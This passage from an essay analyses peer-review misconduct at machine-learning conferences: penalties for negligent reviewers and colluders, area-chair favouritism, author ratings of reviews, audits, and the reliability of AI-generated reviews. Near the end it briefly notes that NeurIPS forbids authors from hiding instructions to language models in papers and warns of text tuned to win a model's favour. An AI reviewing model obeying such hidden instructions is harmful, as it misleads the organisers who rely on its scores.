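| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | Rejects papers whose authors fail to register or complete their checklists on time | Late work | Not given |
| CVPR 2025 | Rejects papers by "highly irresponsible" reviewers | Poor work | 19 papers |
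| NeurIPS 2025, main program | Rejects papers by grossly negligent reviewers | Poor work | 11 cases |
| EMNLP 2025 | Rejects papers by irresponsible reviewers | Poor work | 82 papers |
| ICML 2026 | May reject all papers by any author of a paper involved in collusion or other abuse | Collusion and other abuse | Not given for collusion |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Rejects colluders' papers and may tell other conferences and employers | Collusion | Not given |

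The EMNLP figure, from the program chairs' email to authors, is about 1% of the conference's 8,174 submissions. The 11 NeurIPS cases are about 0.05% of its submissions. The two conferences may use different thresholds, so EMNLP's reviewers were not necessarily worse.

It is unclear how much these penalties improve reviewing. NeurIPS calls its 2025 pilot successful but gives no figures for how many more reviews arrived on time or how many were better. The withholding rule could still plausibly work, because authors badly want to see their reviews and the penalty ends as soon as they finish their own reviewing.

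Rejecting a negligent reviewer's paper also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong. A student could lose a year's work because a senior co-author wrote two careless sentences about another paper. Conferences can reply that co-authors know the rule and can press each other to review properly, but a student may have little influence over a professor. Banning the reviewer's own future submissions would be fairer, though it would come too late to improve this year's reviews.

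The penalty for poor reviews gives area chairs some power over reviewers too. Carla could flag a stranger's thin review and overlook an equally thin one from Dan. The program chairs check the reviews she flags, but they are much less likely to notice the ones she lets pass.

### The area-chair pilot

In 2026, NeurIPS applied both penalties to area chairs. Area chairs who are also authors can't see the reviews of their own papers until they have finished their assigned meta-reviews, including the new ones due before authors reply. Their co-authors lose access as well. If an area chair writes very poor meta-reviews or ignores the reviewers despite help from the senior area chair, the conference may reject the area chair's papers or ban them from taking part in future.

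This targets late and poor work, but it could slightly increase the use of personal contacts. Carla can't write a proper meta-review while a review is missing, so a stranger's lateness may now keep her from seeing the reviews of her own paper. Her quickest solution may be to ask Dan. NeurIPS tells area chairs to discuss unresponsive reviewers with their senior area chair, which should help if the senior area chair answers quickly.

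The early meta-review may make one kind of favouritism harder. Carla has to tell the authors and reviewers which objections matter before she sees the authors' reply, which NeurIPS describes as "effectively making a promise". If she leaves out a serious flaw, the reviewer who found it can object. If she lists the flaw and later accepts the paper without a convincing answer, the reviewers can see that she did. But she can still choose the reviewers who decide what counts as a serious flaw.

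### Penalties for collusion

Penalties for collusion are severe but depend on catching offenders. If a penalty would hurt an author 50 times as much as a favourable review would help, it would deter a purely self-interested author only if the chance of getting caught were above 2%. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, reviewers still marked down rivals when organisers audited 1% of dishonest reviews and banned the offenders from submitting for two rounds, which suggests that rare checks can be a weak deterrent.

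Agarwal and colleagues say that ICML's rule puts extra responsibility on the leaders of research groups, who may lose all their papers because of one co-author's abuse. A professor with 15 submissions therefore has a strong reason to ask how each group member behaves. But the rule also discourages reporting, because a student who reports a colluding adviser could lose every paper they wrote together. ICML's penalty is discretionary, so the program chairs could promise to spare the papers of anyone who reports abuse they took no part in.

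NeurIPS also, oddly, has different people decide negligence and collusion cases. According to its announcement of the area-chair pilot, cases of serious negligence go to the scientific integrity chair and the ethics board. In collusion cases, which can end with a letter to someone's employer, the program chairs make the final decision because time is short. But the program chairs could remove a suspected colluder from a paper immediately and let an independent panel decide guilt after the conference. NeurIPS already reserves the right to investigate breaches of its separate Code of Ethics after publication and to revoke a paper's published status.

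### Letting authors rate reviews

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) proposes that authors rate their reviewers and that good reviewers earn public credit. Authors may retaliate by giving low ratings to reviewers who recommend rejection. The paper cites a NeurIPS 2022 study in which authors were more likely to find a review helpful if it recommended acceptance.

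Their solution is to release each review in two parts:

1. Authors first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions.
2. They rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions are constructive. They can also flag a review that looks AI-written.
3. They then see the weaknesses and the score, and can no longer change their rating.

Kim, Lee and Lee propose showing the area chair how the submission's authors rated each review, along with the reviewer's average rating across all the papers they reviewed. They would also give badges to the top 10% and 30% of reviewers, which conferences could use when choosing area chairs.

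This should reduce retaliation, but authors can often guess the verdict from the first part. A reviewer who lists one minor strength and asks why the main experiment is missing probably won't recommend acceptance. Reviewers could respond by padding the list of strengths. The proposal includes a length limit to prevent this, partly because the NeurIPS study found that people rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra length adds no information.

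Ratings may also drive volunteers away. Kim, Lee and Lee acknowledge this and expect the badges to attract enough people to make up for the loss, but they have no trial showing this. They recommend a survey and then a pilot in a workshop or small track. Money also limits rewards. ICML planned to reward its top 10% of reviewers in 2024 and had to cut the number, although in 2026 it offered free registration to the top 25%.

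The proposal targets poor work and explicitly leaves collusion to other methods. It could help people who trade favours. If Dan reviews a friend's paper and the friend recognises him, the friend can give him a top rating. Averaging in ratings from the other papers he reviews dilutes this, but favours could still help him get a badge and later become an area chair. The proposal would also credit reviewers for the later influence of papers they reviewed, which would give them another reason to bid on papers they recognise from famous laboratories.

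ICML 2026 asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers, and the organisers alerted area chairs when the ranking differed greatly from the reviewers' scores. If Dan gave a high score to an author's lowest-ranked paper, the alert might prompt someone to reread his review. This could catch unplanned favouritism, but an author who had arranged a favourable review could rank that paper first to avoid an alert.

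### Restricting who may review

Organisers could also try to improve reviewing by letting only people with accepted papers review, as ICLR does for reciprocal reviewers in 2027. Li and colleagues simulated a similar rule. Only agents with an accepted paper could review, and they could submit three papers per round, while other agents could submit one. About 70% of agents qualified at the start.

When everyone reviewed honestly, the agents who qualified at the start had 0.285 acceptances per round and the others had 0.282. When reviewers could mark down rivals, the figures rose to 0.316 and 0.287. Only established agents could review, so only they could lower a competitor's score.

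The researchers then let the population grow from 500 to 2,000 by adding newcomers who were, on average, as able as the incumbents. Each acceptance stopped counting towards eligibility after a limited number of rounds.

| How long an acceptance counts | Incumbents' lead when everyone is honest | Lead when reviewers can collude and mark down rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 0.9 percentage points | 2.7 percentage points |
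| 24 rounds | 0.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

The lead is the difference in acceptance rate per paper. Each round represents one conference cycle, so 24 rounds are about three years. A long eligibility period helps newcomers slightly if reviewers are honest, because one success keeps them in the pool for longer, but it mainly protects incumbents if reviewers are dishonest. The extra advantage from dishonesty was 2.9 points with a population of 2,000 and 1.4 points with a population of 5,000.

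These are modest effects from an artificial conference with no area chairs, and they don't show that ICLR's reviewers behave this way. They are still a good reason to keep other routes into the reviewer pool open, such as the trial reviews at ICML 2020. A conference deciding which reviewers to remove should also judge them by their reviews rather than by how many papers they have had accepted.

### Recording why an area chair chose someone

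The evidence on late replacements and missing records suggests several further options. They follow from that evidence rather than from a published proposal, though conferences already have partial versions of a few. The simplest is a short form that area chairs fill in whenever they choose a reviewer by hand. It would ask for:

- how the area chair knows the reviewer, with "not at all" as one answer;
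- who suggested the reviewer;
- why this person suits the paper better than the next few on OpenReview's ranking;
- what the area chair thought of the paper before making the choice.

This targets favouritism while still letting Carla choose Dan if he is the best person available. It would take little time. At two minutes per reviewer, it would have taken about 16 hours in total for the 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited at ICML 2026, spread over 1,728 area chairs. ICLR requires area chairs to add one reviewer by hand to every paper, so an area chair with 15 papers would spend half an hour.

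People may write "expert in the area" on the form every time, or lie. Many researchers do break rules that are hard to enforce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports an ICML 2026 survey in which 36.5% of reviewers under the looser language-model policy admitted at least one use that it explicitly forbade. But a form would make dishonesty easier to punish. Now, Carla breaks no rule by saying nothing about her friendship with Dan. If she ticked "not at all" and Dan's profile listed her as his adviser, she would have made a false statement.

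Honest answers from area chairs about whether they knew the reviewers they chose would be useful even without an investigation. Program chairs could publish how many reviewers area chairs chose by hand, how many of those they knew, and how those reviewers' scores compared with the other scores on the same papers. The records that OpenReview's guides describe don't contain enough information to do this.

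### Limiting repeated choices

A conference could require approval if an area chair picks the same reviewer by hand more than, say, twice in three years. Matches made by software would not count.

Some repetition happens by chance. Suppose a subject has 200 suitable reviewers and each area chair picks five at random every year. The chance that an area chair picks at least one of the same people in two consecutive years is

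$$1-\frac{\binom{195}{5}}{\binom{200}{5}} \approx 0.12$$

If 1,700 area chairs made their picks without preferring anyone, about 200 would still pick the same person again. Only about 0.3%, or around five area chairs, would pick the same person three years running. Innocent repeats would be more common than this in practice, because real area chairs have good reasons to return to someone reliable.

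A strict limit could hurt small fields, where there may be only four people who can check a certain kind of proof. Requiring the senior area chair's approval would be better than a ban. A limit would also be easy to avoid, because two area chairs could pick each other's friends.

Li and colleagues' simulation offers indirect evidence that monitoring repeated favours has a limited effect. When a pair inflated each other's scores twice within five rounds, the organisers caught them 30% of the time. When agents could have any number of allies, this monitoring reduced the loss in the total quality of accepted papers from 40% to 35%. The simulated agents were authors reviewing each other's papers, so an area chair and a reviewer might respond differently.

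### A second person's approval

ICML and NeurIPS already involve the senior area chair when an area chair wants a reviewer from outside the pool. They could also do this when an area chair picks an acquaintance from the pool, or adds a reviewer from it after reading the other reviews. Both give the area chair more opportunity to favour a paper.

The check could delay urgent reviews, and a senior area chair responsible for a hundred papers may approve everything. Carla may also be friends with the senior area chair. Choosing the reviewer at random would avoid some of these problems. Carla could list ten qualified people, including some she doesn't know, and OpenReview could invite them in random order until one accepts. She could still suggest Dan but couldn't count on getting him. Researchers could also use the random invitations to compare area chairs' acquaintances with equally qualified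 strangers.

The list needs to be long because most people decline. Even with a long list, reviewers who know Carla are more likely to accept the invitation, so random invitations would reduce her influence but not remove it.

### Publishing names or bids

A year or two after deciding on a paper, conferences could name the people who handled it. Outsiders could then look for ties that the conference missed, and area chairs might choose more carefully if they expected this.

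Naming reviewers after a short delay would offer critics little protection, since a student may need a job from a professor whose paper they rejected three years earlier. People who fear retaliation may decline to review or may write kinder reviews. Naming reviewers could also make favours easier to trade, because an author could check whether a reviewer wrote the review they promised.

A safer version would name only area chairs, and only on accepted papers. Area chairs are usually more senior than reviewers, and authors have little reason to retaliate against someone who accepted their paper. Outsiders could see whether an area chair had repeatedly accepted papers by old friends. They still couldn't see that Carla had chosen Dan, or that an area chair had unfairly rejected a rival's paper. Authors would also learn which area chair had accepted their paper, and might return the favour.

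Researchers could also use bids to measure how often honest people bid on each other's papers, which they need to know before they can judge whether a pattern looks suspicious. A conference could release a random sample of its bids with the names removed. If it released each bid with probability $s$, it would reveal both halves of a mutual bid with probability $s^2$. With $s$ at 10%, a conference with 1,000 pairs of mutual bidders, with one bid in each direction per pair, would reveal about ten pairs. Researchers could multiply by 100 to estimate the total, but chance alone would often make the estimate wrong by 300 or more.

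This sample would be almost useless for catching a particular pair, but it would also expose fewer innocent people. It still would not guarantee privacy, because someone who bid on six papers about one rare method may be easy to recognise, especially after those papers appear with their authors' names. The AAMAS 2021 bidding data protected people better by omitting the papers' authors, but this made the data less useful for studying collusion.

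### Auditors and shared records

Independent auditors could study names, bids and manual choices without publishing them. They would need to serve for several years and have access to more than one conference, because a preference for certain friends may become visible only over time. Someone other than the program chairs should appoint them.

The ISCA 2019 case gives some support for using outside investigators, since only the inquiry that relied on them found misconduct. But that inquiry also had a new witness and leaked documents, so independence was not the only difference.

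Auditors could start with a random sample. If area chairs had a recorded tie to 1% of the reviewers they picked by hand, a sample of 300 choices would include at least one such case about 95% of the time:

$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

That would help measure how often area chairs choose people they know. The auditors would still have to read the reviews and ask questions to judge whether a choice was improper.

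Giving auditors access to confidential records creates another way for the records to leak. To reduce that risk, auditors could work inside OpenReview without downloading anything, see names only when they need them, and publish only totals. Even if privacy law does not require everyone's consent, organisers would need to tell reviewers about the audits in advance. The auditors would need some knowledge of the field, so some would probably have friends among the people they audit and would have to withdraw from those cases.

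NeurIPS and ICML rules already allow both conferences to share offenders' names with other conferences, which can stop someone from moving to a new conference after each ban. Sharing names also spreads mistakes, particularly when program chairs decided the case in a hurry. A fair system would list only people with confirmed findings against them, not those whom software has merely flagged. It would also show them their entry, allow an appeal and delete the entry after a fixed time.

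### Can AI reviews serve as an outside check?

A language model has no personal ties to the program committee, so its score for an anonymized paper should not depend on who asked for the review. A large gap between its score and Dan's might be worth investigating.

AI can already help with poor reviewing. Arbuzov and colleagues describe a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a language model gave reviewers feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews. AAAI went further in 2026 and added a labelled AI review to every paper in full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people surveyed after this pilot preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a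 human would probably have caught.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure it used. Editors and authors had considered these human reviews unusually good. This is strong evidence that AI can write useful reviews, but a check on favouritism also needs reliable scores.

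The best models match other reviewers' scores better than a single human reviewer does. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured the correlation between one reviewer's score and the average of two others. It was 0.25 for a human and between 0.13 and 0.53 for twenty models, 16 of which beat the human. The models' rankings of papers were more useful than their raw ratings. GPT-6 Astra's ratings were no better than chance at separating accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers, but its rankings put the accepted paper ahead in 72% of pairs. Gemini 4 Argon's rankings did so in 92%. The ICLR 2026 decisions were already public, and some models might have seen them in training, so the planned test on ICLR 2027 decisions should be more informative about those models.

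Adding more AI models helps less than one might expect. In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Mueller (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. They missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans.

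A simple formula shows why shared errors matter so much. If $n$ reviewers are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is worth as much as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

reviewers with independent errors. For eight models and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 2.6. Even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 3.3. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none made the models' judgements independent while also improving their scores.

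*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI-written reviews of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one of each. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average score in 82% of pairs using human reviews, 71% using AI reviews, and 88% using both. These figures measure agreement with area chairs, who may have trusted human reviews more, so they are weaker evidence about which scores were right.

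AI scores are too imprecise to expose a single reviewer who inflates a friend's score. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about the same as at NIPS 2014, and a correlation of 0.4 with the AI's. Human scores would then vary around the values predicted from the AI's scores with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If friends added two points and a conference flagged reviews at least two points above the prediction, it would catch about half of the friends and wrongly flag about 10% of honest reviews, which would have been over 7,000 reviews at ICLR 2026.

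Some of those honest reviewers would be specialists who saw value in an unusual paper when all the models had missed it. Authors may also learn to write for the models. NeurIPS forbids hidden instructions to models but warns of a "gray zone" in which authors adjust their text so that a model will rate it more favourably.

AI scores could be more useful for comparing large groups of reviews. Auditors could take 500 reviews by people whom area chairs knew and chose by hand, and check whether the scores exceeded the AI's predictions by more than scores from software-assigned reviewers did. Most of the random variation would average out, so auditors could probably detect a difference of 0.2 points. Such a difference could still have an innocent explanation, since area chairs may turn to people they know for papers that the AI scores too low.
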